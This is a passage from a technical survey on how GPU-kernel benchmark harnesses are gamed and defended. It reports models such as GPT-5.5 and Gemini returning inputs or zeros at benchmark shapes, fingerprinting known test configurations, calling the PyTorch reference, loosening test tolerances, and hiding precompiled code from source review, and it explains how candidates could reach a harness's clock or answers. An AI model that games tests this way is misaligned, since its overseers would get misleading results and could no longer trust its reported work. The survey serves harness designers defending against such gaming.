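KernelBench's original harness has the same weakness as the IOI's graders, because the candidate runs in the harness's own Python process. A designer can follow Mareš's advice for the correctness check by sending the output to another process, but it is harder to move the timing out of the candidate's process.

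### Why short kernels do not fit the model

Contest judges measure CPU time and wall-clock time, and neither suits GPU work. CPU time leaves out the time the GPU spends computing, and wall-clock time includes starting the process and setting up the GPU. GPU timing events avoid both problems, but as *PyGPUBench* points out, a program has to record them in the process that launches the kernel, so a parent process can't use them to time a kernel that its child launches.

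The difference in scale is just as serious. For one of their problems, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, Lin and colleagues calculate a speed-of-light bound of 0.06 milliseconds. In the *KREX* measurements, start-up and compilation took about 2.1 seconds of the median job, roughly 35,000 times that bound.

A harness with a contest judge's timing precision would have trouble measuring such a kernel, even if it excluded start-up time. According to Mareš, random noise in contest timings can reach a few tens of milliseconds. An error of 20 milliseconds is 1% of a 2-second program's running time, but over 300 times the running time of a 0.06-millisecond kernel.

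A harness could bring the error back to 1% by making about 33,000 calls and timing them together from outside. But if all the calls use the same input, the candidate can cache the answer. The kernel in this example moves about 126 megabytes of data, so separate data for each call would take about 4.2 terabytes, more than the 192 gigabytes of memory on a B200. If the harness generated the inputs between calls, the measured time would include that work.

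The contest model works better for slow kernels. The honest eigensolver described earlier needed about 107 milliseconds for a large batch of matrices, so 50 calls take about 5.35 seconds, and an error of 20 milliseconds is below 0.4%. The parent's clock can then at least check the one inside the child. If a replaced timer showed 1 millisecond per call, the 50 calls would account for only 0.05 seconds, leaving more than 5 seconds of the parent's measurement unexplained.

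### PyGPUBench's compromise

PyGPUBench, from the GPU MODE community, accepts that the clock must share a process with the candidate and tries to make the clock and the answers hard to reach. It combines six measures:

1. The main benchmark code is compiled C++, as described earlier.
2. The library starts a separate Python process for the benchmark, so the original process never runs submitted code. *PyGPUBench* now asks for the kernel's name, so that the user's test script doesn't have to import submitted code at all.
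3. The new process writes its results to a temporary file instead of passing them back through Python, which the candidate may have altered. Before the candidate runs, the library removes the file's name from the disk, so that no program can open the file by name. Programs that already have it open can still use it.
4. The library keeps the prepared inputs hidden and copies them back just before the launch.
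5. That copy leaves the input in the L2 cache, so the library has to clear the cache before the launch. To stop the candidate from starting work during this interval, the library initially puts wrong values, called canaries, in less than 1% of the input. It corrects them only after clearing the cache.
6. When the kernel finishes, a checking kernel follows almost immediately and examines blocks of the output in random order.

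Writing 128 megabytes, the size of a B200's L2 cache, takes roughly 16 microseconds at 8 terabytes per second. Without the canaries, a small kernel could compute the correct output on another stream in that time. With canaries in 0.5% of the input, a matrix row of 4,096 numbers contains about 20 wrong ones, so a candidate that multiplied the matrix early would get almost every output wrong.

Canaries protect less well when each output depends on only one input number. Doubling every number too early, for example, would make only 0.5% of the outputs wrong. That result would pass a test that requires 99% of elements to match, though not one that requires all of them to match. Correcting the canaries also brings those values back into the cache, which PyGPUBench's developers accept because the share is so small.

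The random order works because a GPU checks many blocks at once. An H100 has 132 groups of processing cores. If each group starts by checking one randomly chosen block while a tenth of the blocks are still unfinished, the chance that all 132 miss the unfinished blocks is about one in a million. The check may introduce a small timing error, since parts of the checking kernel are already on the GPU, using memory, while the last parts of the candidate finish.

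The developers write that vulnerabilities remain despite these measures because "the code is running in the same address space, after all". For instance, removing the name of the results file stops a candidate from finding it by name, but the file is still open in the candidate's process. They argue that an attack now takes much more sophistication, and that a reward-hacking language model is still rather unlikely to produce a compiled extension that carries one out.

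A finding by Lin and colleagues makes the second part of that argument look weaker. Some submissions to their harness contained precompiled machine code, stored as text and loaded at run time to avoid source review. These submissions show that a designer can't count on optimizers to stay within ordinary Python. They don't show that PyGPUBench has failed, because loading hidden machine code is easier than finding a clock in another program's memory.

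### Isolating a whole solution or a whole model

Lin and colleagues compile and run each solution in its own process, mainly so that one solution cannot affect the next. If a process crashes or takes longer than 300 seconds, the harness can discard it and start another without interrupting the rest of the benchmark. Only one benchmark runs on a GPU at a time.

The candidate keeps its memory between calls inside that process. The harness calls it 180 times per workload, with ten warm-up calls and 50 timed calls in each of three trials. Problems often have 16 workloads, which makes 2,880 calls if one process handles them all. The process boundary does not stop the candidate from storing answers during those calls and reusing them, so the harness still needs its other defences against caching.

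The harness runs and times the reference separately so that the candidate can't slow it down. It then sends the reference's outputs and timings to the process that runs the candidate, because the comparison happens there. This puts the correct answers in the candidate's own process, closer than they would be in a contest.

*RealisticTritonBench* places the boundary around a complete AI framework. Its 31 tasks come from changes that developers made to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models. The evaluation puts each generated kernel into the framework, inside a prepared container with fixed software versions, and then applies three kinds of test where they are available:

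- Unit tests check the kernel's own output.
- An accuracy test checks whether the model still does as well on a standard benchmark.
- A latency test measures, from outside the framework, the time until the first token (a word or part of a word) and the time for each further token.

The benchmark's developers argue that cheating is difficult because only a real improvement can speed up the whole system. Averaged over five models, 43% of the solutions passed all the unit tests, but only 19% also passed the extra tests, which require a solution to keep the model's accuracy and stay within the latency limit.

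Timing a whole model gives a less precise measurement of the kernel, however. If the kernel takes a share f of the original running time and becomes k times faster, the speedup of the whole system is:

S = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 5% of the runtime gives a whole-system speedup of only 1.026, while measurements vary by about 1% from run to run. The benchmark accepts any speedup of at least 0.98, so a kernel that takes 1% of the runtime could take three times as long and still pass, with a whole-system speedup of 0.9804.

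The small effect also limits the gain from cheating. A candidate that skipped all the work of a kernel that takes 5% of the runtime could speed up the system by at most a factor of 1.053. Since the accuracy and latency tests are separate, a candidate that could tell them apart might still do less work in the latency test. Scoring the answers the model gives during the latency test would close that gap.

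| Harness | What gets a new process | Where the clock runs | Where the correct answers are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contest judge with Isolate | Each test | Outside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox |
| PyGPUBench | Each benchmark | In compiled code in the candidate's process | In the candidate's process |
| Lin and colleagues | Each solution | In the candidate's process | In the candidate's process |
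| RealisticTritonBench, latency test | The whole framework | Outside the framework | In a separate accuracy test |

PyGPUBench keeps the answers near the candidate because a checker in another process would take longer to start. A harness can combine the two approaches by checking some calls immediately and sending the outputs of others to a process that the candidate can't reach.

### Protecting the grading files

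A separate process offers little protection if the candidate can change the files that the harness uses. In one case that Forišek describes, the judge compared outputs with a program named fc. A submission wrote its own program named fc, which the judge ran instead. The fake fc copied the correct answer into the submission's output file, reported a match and deleted itself, so the judge graded later submissions normally.

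The judge can prevent this by comparing outputs outside the sandbox and calling the comparison program by its full path. Isolate also makes the system's directories read-only by default. GPU harnesses written in Python face a similar risk, because Python normally looks for modules in the script's own directory first. A candidate that can write to that directory can add a file that the harness later imports instead of the intended module.

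If the judge feeds a program its input from a file, that file must be accessible inside the sandbox, and the ucw.cz manual warns that the program can manipulate it. The checker should therefore use its own copy of the input, just as a GPU harness should keep the original tensors away from the candidate.

Making a file read-only does not keep it secret. According to Mareš, submissions could surprisingly often read secret inputs or even correct outputs because the system was misconfigured. Compilation is a particular danger because a compiler can copy any file it can read into the finished program. The submission can then read the copy at run time, even in a sandbox that doesn't contain the original file. The compiler therefore also needs a sandbox that doesn't contain the answers. The judge should also keep secrets such as the test number out of the command that starts a program, because other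 users of a Linux machine can normally see a command's arguments.

The same separation helps with GPU kernels, which take long enough to compile that designers want to keep the compiled code. A harness can compile the candidate in one sandbox, then time it in a fresh sandbox that has read-only access to the compiled code but not to any answers from earlier runs. The harness should choose its inputs after compilation so that the compiled code can't contain the answers.

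AI agents add another risk because they often edit the project that contains the tests. RealisticTritonBench evaluates kernels in an environment prepared in advance. A harness that does this should copy in only the files the task allows the agent to change, and take the tests from a clean copy.

### Channels that stay open

Linux namespaces don't fully separate some kernel features, such as the keyring, which stores cryptographic keys. A program can leave data in a keyring that a program in a later sandbox can read. File locks can carry information between sandboxes that run at the same time and can reach the same file. Isolate blocks the system calls for keyrings and file locks by default.

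In 2012, Mareš and Blackham expected new kinds of kernel object to come with new namespaces, which would make Isolate easy to extend. The list of blocked calls shows that this hasn't always happened. They also noted that they could not prove their list of risks complete, because that would require proving the whole Linux kernel correct.

A submission can also leak information through the judge's feedback. Mareš estimates that it can send out 13 bits about each secret test through the time and memory figures that some contests report.

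Programs on one machine also share caches and memory bandwidth, so one program can slow down another without exchanging any data with it. Laaksonen and Talvitie (2020) run the submissions to their contest system, CSES, in Isolate on separate judge servers, which they set up to keep jobs from disturbing each other's times. Mareš describes how a program that spreads its data over several processor cores can use several caches and run faster, even though the judge adds up the time of all its threads. Tying the sandbox to one core removes this advantage.

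NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into as many as seven hardware-separated partitions, each with its own processing cores, memory channels and share of the L2 cache. A harness could use the partitions to time several candidates at once, but Gu, Levine and colleagues found in *Behind Bars* that the separation on an H100 is incomplete.

Tests confirmed that programs in one partition can't push another partition's data out of the L2 cache. The interference comes from memory barriers, which make a GPU complete its memory operations in a fixed order. A barrier in one partition slows down a certain kind of memory read in the others. Programs rarely request barriers directly, but kernel launches, some memory operations, and the start or end of a GPU process all trigger them. A program could time its own reads to recognize which language model was running in another partition and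 estimate the length of that model's inputs and outputs.

The interference means that a candidate's benchmark time may depend on how often its neighbour launches kernels. The effect could be small, since Gu and colleagues observed it for one special type of read. A designer can measure it by timing the same kernel next to an idle partition and next to a busy one. Running one candidate at a time on each GPU, as Lin and colleagues do, removes the neighbour.

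### What a perfect boundary would leave open

If no candidate could reach a harness's clock, reference or comparison, and the harness cleared everything between submissions, its reports would be free of tampering and of influence from earlier submissions. Candidates could no longer gain by replacing the timer, slowing the baseline or reusing answers left behind by the reference.

The cached eigensolver would still run in 1.203 milliseconds, because it kept the answers in its own memory. Starting a new process for every call would erase them, but if inputs repeat, the optimizer could compute the answers beforehand and include them in the submitted code.

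A weak check doesn't become stronger either. The softmax kernel that returned near-uniform garbage would pass from inside any sandbox.

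## Randomized inputs and hidden tests

A harness can strengthen a weak check by testing the candidate on more inputs, drawing them at random, and hiding some from the optimizer. How much this helps depends on which inputs the candidate gets wrong and what the optimizer knows about the tests.

### How many random tests are enough

Suppose a candidate gives a wrong answer on a fraction p of all inputs, and the harness draws n inputs independently. Each test misses the error with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

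| Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Chance that 5 tests miss it | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | practically 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 59% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 2,995 |

KernelBench's five tests are weak evidence of correctness on their own. A candidate that is wrong on 45% of inputs still has a 5% chance of passing all five. With 100 tests, a candidate that is wrong on 3% of inputs has the same chance of passing them all.

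If a search submits 1,000 candidates that are each wrong on 10% of inputs, about 590 of them will pass five tests. With 100 tests, probably none will.

GPU tests often do better than the table suggests, because one input contains many numbers. The input to KernelBench's ReLU task has 1.6 billion. If a bug affects one value in a million, a single input should produce about 1,600 wrong elements, so five inputs can be enough to catch ordinary bugs in simple functions. Having many values doesn't help with a bug that depends only on the input's shape, because inputs of the same shape either all trigger it or all miss it.

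The fraction p in the formula refers to the inputs that the harness draws, not those that users will have. If the harness never draws the kind of input that exposes an error, p is zero and the candidate passes no matter how many tests the harness runs.

### Checking a matrix product without recomputing it

More tests usually require more runs of the reference. Matrix multiplication is an exception because Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product without computing it. Suppose a candidate receives two n × n matrices A and B and returns C.

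1. After the candidate has returned C, the harness draws a vector r of n random zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r.
4. It accepts C if the two resulting vectors are equal.

The vectors are always equal if C is correct. If C is wrong, at least one row of AB − C contains a nonzero number d in some position j. That row times r equals d × rⱼ plus a sum that doesn't depend on rⱼ. At most one of the two possible values of rⱼ can make this total zero, whatever the sum is. The check therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and k rounds with new vectors all miss it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

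Each round needs three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or about 6n² operations. At size 4,096 this is about 101 million, compared with 137 billion for the full product. Twenty rounds take about 2 billion operations, 1.5% as many as the full product, and reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million. The saving in time is smaller because the GPU still has to read all three matrices. In BF16, this takes an H100 about 0.03 milliseconds if it handles all 20 vectors together, while the full product takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.

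The check also never computes the right answer, so there is no reference output in memory for a candidate to return. But the harness must draw r after it receives C. If r were available earlier, a candidate could use it to construct a wrong matrix whose product with r is still correct.

The argument above assumes exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two vectors differ slightly even when C is correct, so the harness needs a tolerance, which can let small errors pass. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) replaces the zeros and ones with normally distributed random numbers. In exact arithmetic, this version misses an error with probability zero. In floating-point arithmetic, one round has a small chance of missing an error, which depends on the error and the precision, and the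 chance that every round misses it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

Low precision can still hide a single wrong element. If A and B contain standard normal numbers, a typical element of a 4,096 × 4,096 product has a magnitude of about 64. Storing C in BF16 changes each element by about 0.1, and multiplying by a random normal vector combines 4,096 of these changes into a difference of about 7. An error of 6 in one element would be hard to distinguish from this rounding difference. An element-by-element comparison with absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01 would catch the error, because it allows a difference of only about 0.65. Freivalds' method is better at finding errors that affect many elements.

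### Secret tests and hostile inputs

Programming contests supplement random inputs with handwritten tests, because random inputs rarely have the special structure that breaks a program. For example, a sorting program that always splits a list at its first element is fast on shuffled lists but very slow on sorted ones, and a random shuffle of just 15 numbers comes out sorted about once in 1.3 trillion tries. Organizers keep the handwritten tests secret during the contest so that entrants have to solve the problem and not just the tests.

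Codeforces, a contest website, also lets entrants attack each other's programs. In a standard round, the site first runs each submission on a small set of preliminary tests. Entrants who pass can lock their own solution, read the code of others in their group and submit an input that they expect to break it, which is called a hack. The attacker gains points if the hack succeeds and loses points if it fails. Codeforces adds the inputs from successful hacks to the final tests, so they are also used to test everyone else's programs.

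Some hacks make a correct program too slow. Many C++ programs store numbers in a hash table, which divides them among buckets so that a lookup searches only one. In a widely used version of the C++ library, an integer's bucket is its remainder after division by the number of buckets, so anyone can work out the bucket in advance. An attacker can choose numbers that all have the same remainder and therefore share a bucket. Inserting 100,000 of them takes about 5 billion comparisons, and the program exceeds its time limit. The usual defence is to mix each number with a random value that the program draws when it starts. The attacker has to submit the input before the program draws this value, and so cannot predict the buckets.

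With a GPU harness the candidate may be the hostile party, so the harness is the one that should draw its random numbers last.

Harnesses could also test each kernel on inputs designed to break it. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read the kernel, look for assumptions such as "inputs are positive", and write inputs that violate them. They propose this as future work and have not tested it.

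### When every input is positive

KernelBench's ReLU task shows how a narrow input distribution can hide an error completely. ReLU changes only negative numbers, and the task draws its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, so the correct output always equals the input.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that used this. The kernel returned the input unchanged if it had the benchmark's exact shape, 4,096 × 393,216, and ran a real ReLU otherwise. The prompt included the code that generates the inputs, so the model could see both their shape and their distribution. The kernel passed the correctness check and scored a speedup of 374x, the highest in the experiment.

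The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab had already added an optional function to KernelBench that draws inputs from five distributions. Two of these, the exponential and the lognormal, produce only positive numbers. If the harness picked one distribution at random, the ReLU shortcut would pass 40% of the time. If it picked again for each of five tests, the shortcut would pass all of them about 1% of the time.

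KernelBench-Verified, the version by Zhang and colleagues, instead tests every kernel on four fixed variations of the original inputs:

| Change to the inputs | Errors it can expose |
| --- | --- |
| None | Ordinary mistakes |
| Multiply by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the numbers |
| Multiply by 0.01 | Mistakes near zero, such as division by a very small variance |
| Multiply by −1 | Shortcuts that work only for positive numbers |

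On 35 of the 250 tasks (14%), at least one of the seven models had a previously accepted kernel that failed the hidden tests. Of those tasks, 26 were single operations. Changing the sign exposed the most failures.

The hidden tests also catch honest mistakes, so the 14% doesn't measure cheating. One kernel by GPT-5.5 computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is mathematically correct but can lose precision. If the mean is 1,000 and the variance is 1, the formula subtracts 1,000,000 from 1,000,001, and single-precision numbers of that size are 0.0625 apart. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and reached 0.236 on the tripled ones.

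### Shortcuts that survived the hidden tests

Four kernels that Zhang and colleagues consider hacks passed all the hidden tests that applied to them. Two are especially useful to a designer.

The first computes hinge loss, an average over a table of predictions in which each column has its own target, either 1 or −1. Each element of the loss is 1 minus the prediction times the target, or zero if that is negative. The kernel mistakenly applies the targets to rows instead of columns. If both rows of predictions are [1, 0] and the targets are 1 and −1, the correct average is 0.5, but the kernel would return 1. The benchmark's table has 32,768 rows and columns of independent random numbers, so both versions give almost the same average, even if the table is scaled or negated. A designer could expose the error by giving some columns much larger predictions than others.

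The other kernel computes a running product along each row of 32,768 numbers. The product of many numbers between 0 and 1 soon becomes too small for single precision and rounds to zero. The kernel first fills the output with zeros, then stops as soon as the product reaches zero, usually within about 150 numbers.

"Hack" seems too harsh a word for this kernel, which is correct for finite inputs because a product that has reached zero stays zero. But its 4.3x speedup depends on the data. If the numbers were close to 1, the kernel would have to process the whole row. The hidden tests could not show this because they check only correctness, and Zhang and colleagues measure speed only on the original inputs.

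They removed the input values and exact dimensions from the prompts for the four tasks and had the models write new kernels, which no longer contained the shortcuts. This suggests hiding the input distribution helps. Doing so for a whole benchmark is harder because someone has to describe each task's inputs by hand without revealing the details. The four variations are also public now, so an optimizer could write code specifically for them. Random scale factors would be harder to anticipate.

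Randomizing inputs doesn't help if the correct output never changes. Three KernelBench tasks output zero for every possible input, and GPT-5.5 scored speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x on them by returning zeros. Zhang and colleagues found these tasks by running each reference with three random seeds on all four variations and looking for constant outputs, then removed the tasks.

### Kernels that recognize the benchmark

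An optimizer can also raise its score by fingerprinting, which means writing code that recognizes the test configuration and behaves differently for it. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, August 2026) is the most detailed study of fingerprinting in GPU kernels. It uses two suites written in Metal, Apple's language for GPU code. Metal-Sci has 10 scientific tasks, and Metal-ZK has 12 cryptographic tasks on which every output must match exactly.

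Three models took part: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each search worked as follows:

1. The model received a starting kernel and the task's specification.
2. It proposed a new kernel, which the harness tested on the known configurations, usually three.
3. The harness reported whether each result was correct and how fast it was. It kept the new kernel only if the overall score improved.
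4. After 10 to 15 rounds, the harness tested the final kernel once on a held-out configuration. The search never received that result.

The held-out configuration differed in size, parameters or data distribution. The specifications required kernels to work for any parameter values received at run time.

Gallego counts a search as a win if it produces a kernel at least 1.05x as fast as the starting one on the known configurations. Of 65 completed searches, 53 were wins, but 16 of those (30%) failed on the held-out configuration, where the kernel's speedup was below 1.05x or its answer was wrong. Ten of the 16 were slower than the starting kernel, four ran at about the same speed and two gave wrong answers.

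Gallego distinguishes four ways in which a kernel can depend on the known configurations:

| What the optimizer did | Cases | Example | Speedup on known configurations | Speedup on the held-out one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned the code for the known configurations and left it slow for others | 9 failures | Claude Opus 4.7, sumcheck | 8.14x | 0.90x |
| Wrote code for other configurations that gives wrong answers | 2 failures | Gemini 3.1 Pro, lookup argument | 36.5x | Wrong answer |
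| Wrote special code for a held-out configuration named in the specification | 4, counted as successes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Keccak hash | 10.4x | 15.7x |
| Chose a method that suits the statistics of the known data | 3 failures | Gemini 3.1 Pro, bucket scatter | 6.87x | 1.02x |

The remaining two failures were harmless. Those kernels had real improvements, but the starting kernel already ran close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration, so there was nothing left to gain.

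The sumcheck kernel shows why a rule in the specification may not be enough. Sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs, and one of its parameters, d, was 2 in every known configuration and 3 in the held-out one. The specification forbade kernels from treating such parameters as fixed constants. The winning kernel followed this rule by reading d at run time, but it then used fast code if d was 2 and slow code otherwise. The model's explanation called d = 2 "the benchmark case".

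A designer can find that kernel by searching the source for conditions on configuration values. Another of Claude Opus 4.7's kernels had no such condition. It sped up a multiplication routine by keeping a small table in registers, the GPU's fastest memory. On the known configurations, each thread used the routine three times, and the kernel ran 2.10x as fast as the starting one. On the held-out configuration, each thread used it 15 times, the tables no longer fit in the registers, and the kernel ran only 0.34x as fast as the starting one.

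In the bucket-scatter task, the kernel adds points into buckets chosen by random numbers. The points were spread evenly across buckets in the known data, but about 38% of them fell into one bucket in the held-out data. Gemini's kernel assigned each bucket to a single worker, so one worker did much of the work on the held-out data.

The search rewarded only speed on the known configurations, which was enough to produce fingerprinting. The prompt explained how the harness computed the score, but nobody told the models to look for loopholes.

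The 30% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 44% if the 53 wins were independent. The 30% also includes the two harmless failures and leaves out the four kernels written for a disclosed test. Counting only kernels that depended on the known or disclosed configurations gives 18 of 53, or 34%.

All the runs used one type of chip, with one search per model and task. Gallego repeated three of the searches. One gave nearly the same result. The sumcheck search again produced a kernel that was slower on the held-out configuration, but through a different mechanism. The third, for the multiplication routine, found no faster kernel. A language model classified the failures, and a second model that did not see the first one's grades agreed on 15 of 21 cases. The counts for each category are therefore less certain than the finding that fingerprinting occurs.

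### What happens when the test leaks

The specifications of three Metal-ZK tasks named the held-out configuration by mistake. Gallego used this for an experiment in which each of the three models worked on each of these tasks twice, once with the original specification and once with the held-out details removed.

Four of the nine winning kernels contained special code for the held-out configuration under the original specifications, but none of those four did once the details were removed. One other kernel did, probably because the held-out value, a 32-byte hash, is a common standard. That kernel was equally well tuned for every size it handled, so its speed carried over to the held-out configuration.

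The effect on the held-out results was much less clear. Seven of nine kernels passed with the original specifications, and eight passed without the details. Gallego emphasizes GPT-5.5's result on Kyber, a task from post-quantum cryptography, where the held-out speedup fell from 2.31x to 0.68x without the details. The other two models improved on the same task, Gemini from 0.54x to 2.17x and Claude Opus 4.7 from a wrong answer to 2.29x. With only one run per condition, these changes could all be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much disclosure inflates the score. It is still good evidence that disclosure leads models to write special code.

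A hidden test also has to be hard for the optimizer to guess. Standard cryptographic systems use a handful of moduli, so a kernel can have separate code for each one. Gallego recommends held-out configurations that are hard to list in advance. For sizes, this means avoiding obvious choices. Two of the held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed fingerprinting because the models had written special code for powers of two.

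The harness should also measure speed on the held-out configuration. All nine kernels tuned only for known configurations gave correct answers on the held-out one, but eight ran slower there than the starting kernel.

### How much feedback can inflate a score

Even if the optimizer never learns the held-out configuration, it learns something about the known ones from each score it receives. Gallego derives a limit on how far this can raise a measured score above the true average.

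Suppose the harness draws N configurations at random from the population that matters, and let B be the range of possible scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured score of one candidate chosen in advance exceeds its true average by r or more with probability at most exp(−2Nr²/B²).

Feedback lets the optimizer choose among candidates after learning how earlier ones did. But k bits can have only 2ᵏ different values, so they can lead a given search strategy to at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ candidates. To be safe, the bound has to hold for all of them at once. If β is the acceptable chance of being wrong, this gives:

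r = B × √(((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

Take ten rounds in which the harness reports only whether the new kernel beat the old one. This is one bit per round, so k = 10. With β = 0.05:

1. The top of the fraction is 11 × 0.693 + 3.00, or about 10.62.
2. With three configurations, the fraction is 10.62 / 6 = 1.77, and r is 1.33 × B.
3. To reduce r to 0.1 × B, the harness needs 10.62 / (2 × 0.1²), or about 530 configurations.

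In the second step, the margin is larger than the whole range of scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, a measured score of 90 would guarantee only that the true average is above −43. Every possible average meets that bound, so testing on three configurations gives no useful guarantee. Keeping the margin at 0.1, or 10 points on this scale, requires about 35 more configurations for each further bit of feedback.

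Gallego's own harness reported full speeds instead of single bits. Counting 64 bits for each of three speeds over ten rounds gives 1,920 bits, which would require about 67,000 configurations. This estimate is very pessimistic, because most of the digits in a measured time are noise that an optimizer can't use.

The formula gives only an upper limit on inflation, and an optimizer that writes general code may produce none. However, Gallego also proves that fingerprinting can make inflation grow at the same rate as the limit. In one example, a program can sort 48 configurations into 12 groups and run faster or slower on each. Six one-bit comparisons are then enough to raise the expected score by at least 3 points out of 100, and by about 14 in simulations, without changing the true average.

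A designer can apply the result by reporting less. Rounded scores leak fewer bits than exact ones, but they also make honest optimization harder. The held-out result must stay out of the search altogether, because an entrant who can submit repeatedly and see whether each submission passes the held-out test has another source of feedback.

### Whether a kernel should work for every shape

Designers disagree about whether a kernel that works only for the benchmark's shapes has done anything wrong.

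Zhang and colleagues accept such kernels and keep the shapes fixed in their hidden tests. One example is a GPT-5.5 kernel that processes exactly 64 channels. Because this number is fixed at compile time, the compiler can write out all 64 steps without a loop and keep intermediate values in registers. The kernel is 2.2x faster than PyTorch. They argue that programmers write fast GPU code this way, and that testing other shapes would measure robustness instead of optimization.

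*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), AMD's benchmark of 196 tasks, lets AI agents test their kernels on several known shapes. The harness then runs the final kernels on eight AI-generated configurations per task that the agents never saw, including prime-number sizes and very long, thin matrices. To be fair to the candidates, the main measure counts only cases that the original code could handle.

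| Task | Share of those cases the new kernel still got right |
| --- | --- |
| Improve an existing kernel in HIP, AMD's language for GPU code | 93.6% to 100% |
| Improve an existing kernel in Triton, a higher-level language | 90.9% to 99.4% |
| Write a HIP kernel from a PyTorch program | 59.7% to 90.3% |

The ranges cover eight combinations of agent and model. Kernels written from scratch did worst, often because the agent had built a size limit into the code. One was 9.6x faster than PyTorch on the known shapes but accepted at most 32 rows, and a hidden test had 64. It stopped with an error, so a user would notice. A kernel in Gallego's study was more dangerous because it sent a 24-dimensional problem to code for 32 dimensions and returned a wrong answer.

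The disagreement is mostly about what the task requires. In a trained model, a layer's width is fixed, so a kernel for that width is useful. But the number of requests a server handles at once changes constantly, so a kernel that accepts only one value would have little use. A specification should therefore state which dimensions are fixed and give a range for the others. Gallego's specifications required general code, so fingerprinting broke their rules, but it would be legitimate in a task that fixed those parameters.

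Whichever rule a designer chooses, varying only the shape or only the values leaves a gap:

| Kernel | Known shape, new values | New shape, usual values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU that returns its input at the benchmark's shape | Fails on negative values | Passes, because it runs a real ReLU |
| Kernel that accepts at most 32 rows | Passes | Fails if there are more rows |
| Kernel with fast code for the known sizes and slow code for others | Passes | Passes unless the harness measures speed |

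Testing new shapes at random would never have exposed the ReLU shortcut. The harness needs new values at the known shape as well.

### What random inputs cannot show

A correct output on a random input doesn't show when the candidate computed it. The candidate may have done the work outside the timed region or, if the input repeats, looked up the answer (see the section on remembered answers). Random tests also don't show whether the candidate's own code did the work. A candidate that calls PyTorch's function gives correct answers on every input, even if the task was to write a new kernel.

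Random inputs are also unlikely to expose rare triggers. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) point out in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that a kernel could work normally except when its input contains a particular hidden value. If the trigger is one specific 64-bit pattern in a fixed position, a random input has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of setting it off. A million random tests raise that chance to only about 1 in 18 trillion.

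A trigger like this wouldn't raise a benchmark score, so a search for higher scores wouldn't select for one. Such a trigger matters if people plan to use the kernel in real software and don't trust its source.

### Proof instead of tests

Martínez and Sorensen conclude that generated kernels should come with a mathematical proof of correctness. They use Kuiper, a programming framework in which a kernel's source code includes a specification and a proof. For matrix multiplication, the specification requires each output element to equal the sum of products of a row and a column. A verifier checks the proof, and Kuiper then translates the code into CUDA.

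Unlike a test, the proof covers every input and size that the specification allows. It rules out reads and writes outside an array, as well as data races, in which threads access the same memory without coordination. Neither a ReLU that returns negative numbers unchanged nor a kernel with a hidden trigger for wrong answers could meet its specification.

Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents write Kuiper kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. The agents first wrote a version of each kernel that passed KernelBench's tests, then added the specification and proof, using the verifier's error messages to correct mistakes. People reviewed the results and helped with the harder designs.

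Some of the agents' early solutions also avoided the work by calling the PyTorch reference, bypassing the verified kernel or adding a new test program with tolerances loose enough to pass. In Kuiper, a programmer can also tell the verifier to accept a step without proof. The team banned the fake solutions in writing and searched the code for these unproved steps. Some technical lemmas about memory access still lack proofs.

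Even a complete proof would leave several things open:

- **Rounding error.** For some simple operations, Kuiper proves that the floating-point result is exact. The paper's text counts 14 such tasks, while its appendix marks 22. For the rest, the proof treats numbers as if rounding did not exist and gives no limit on the error. One matrix multiplication method satisfied its specification but differed from PyTorch's result by as much as 53.5. A more careful way of adding the numbers reduced the difference to about 0.03, and the specification was the same for both.
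- **The specification.** A proof is only as good as the statement it proves. The published specification for mean squared error allows the kernel to overwrite its input predictions, which PyTorch's function doesn't do. A program that needed the predictions afterwards would have to copy them first.
- **The tools.** The verifier, the translation to CUDA, NVIDIA's compiler and the hardware could all contain errors. So could the small unverified programs that connect each kernel to PyTorch. Every kernel relies on the same main tools, so people can examine those once instead of checking each kernel separately.
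- **Speed.** The proofs say nothing about running time, and the kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA.

The last point limits what proof can do for a benchmark. Requiring a proof would have excluded the two kernels in Gallego's study that gave wrong answers on held-out configurations. But the nine that were correct everywhere and fast only on the known configurations could all have had valid proofs, so a harness would still have to time them on configurations the optimizer had not seen.

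## Detecting and repairing what gets through

Hidden tests can't catch a candidate that just calls PyTorch's own function, so harness designers also inspect candidates that have passed and repair the harness when they find an exploit it missed.

### Four kinds of inspection

Source rules take the least compute of any check. They search the submitted code for required or forbidden features. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) parses each candidate before compiling it and rejects code that defines no CUDA kernel, leaves all of the reference's operations to PyTorch or a similar framework, or changes its input tensors in place.

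An optimizer can satisfy such rules with a fake kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of hack that appeared during training. In one, PyTorch does all the work and a custom kernel only copies the result. In another, a custom kernel runs but the candidate ignores its output. In a third, the candidate defines a kernel but never calls it. A rule that only looks for a kernel definition accepts all three.

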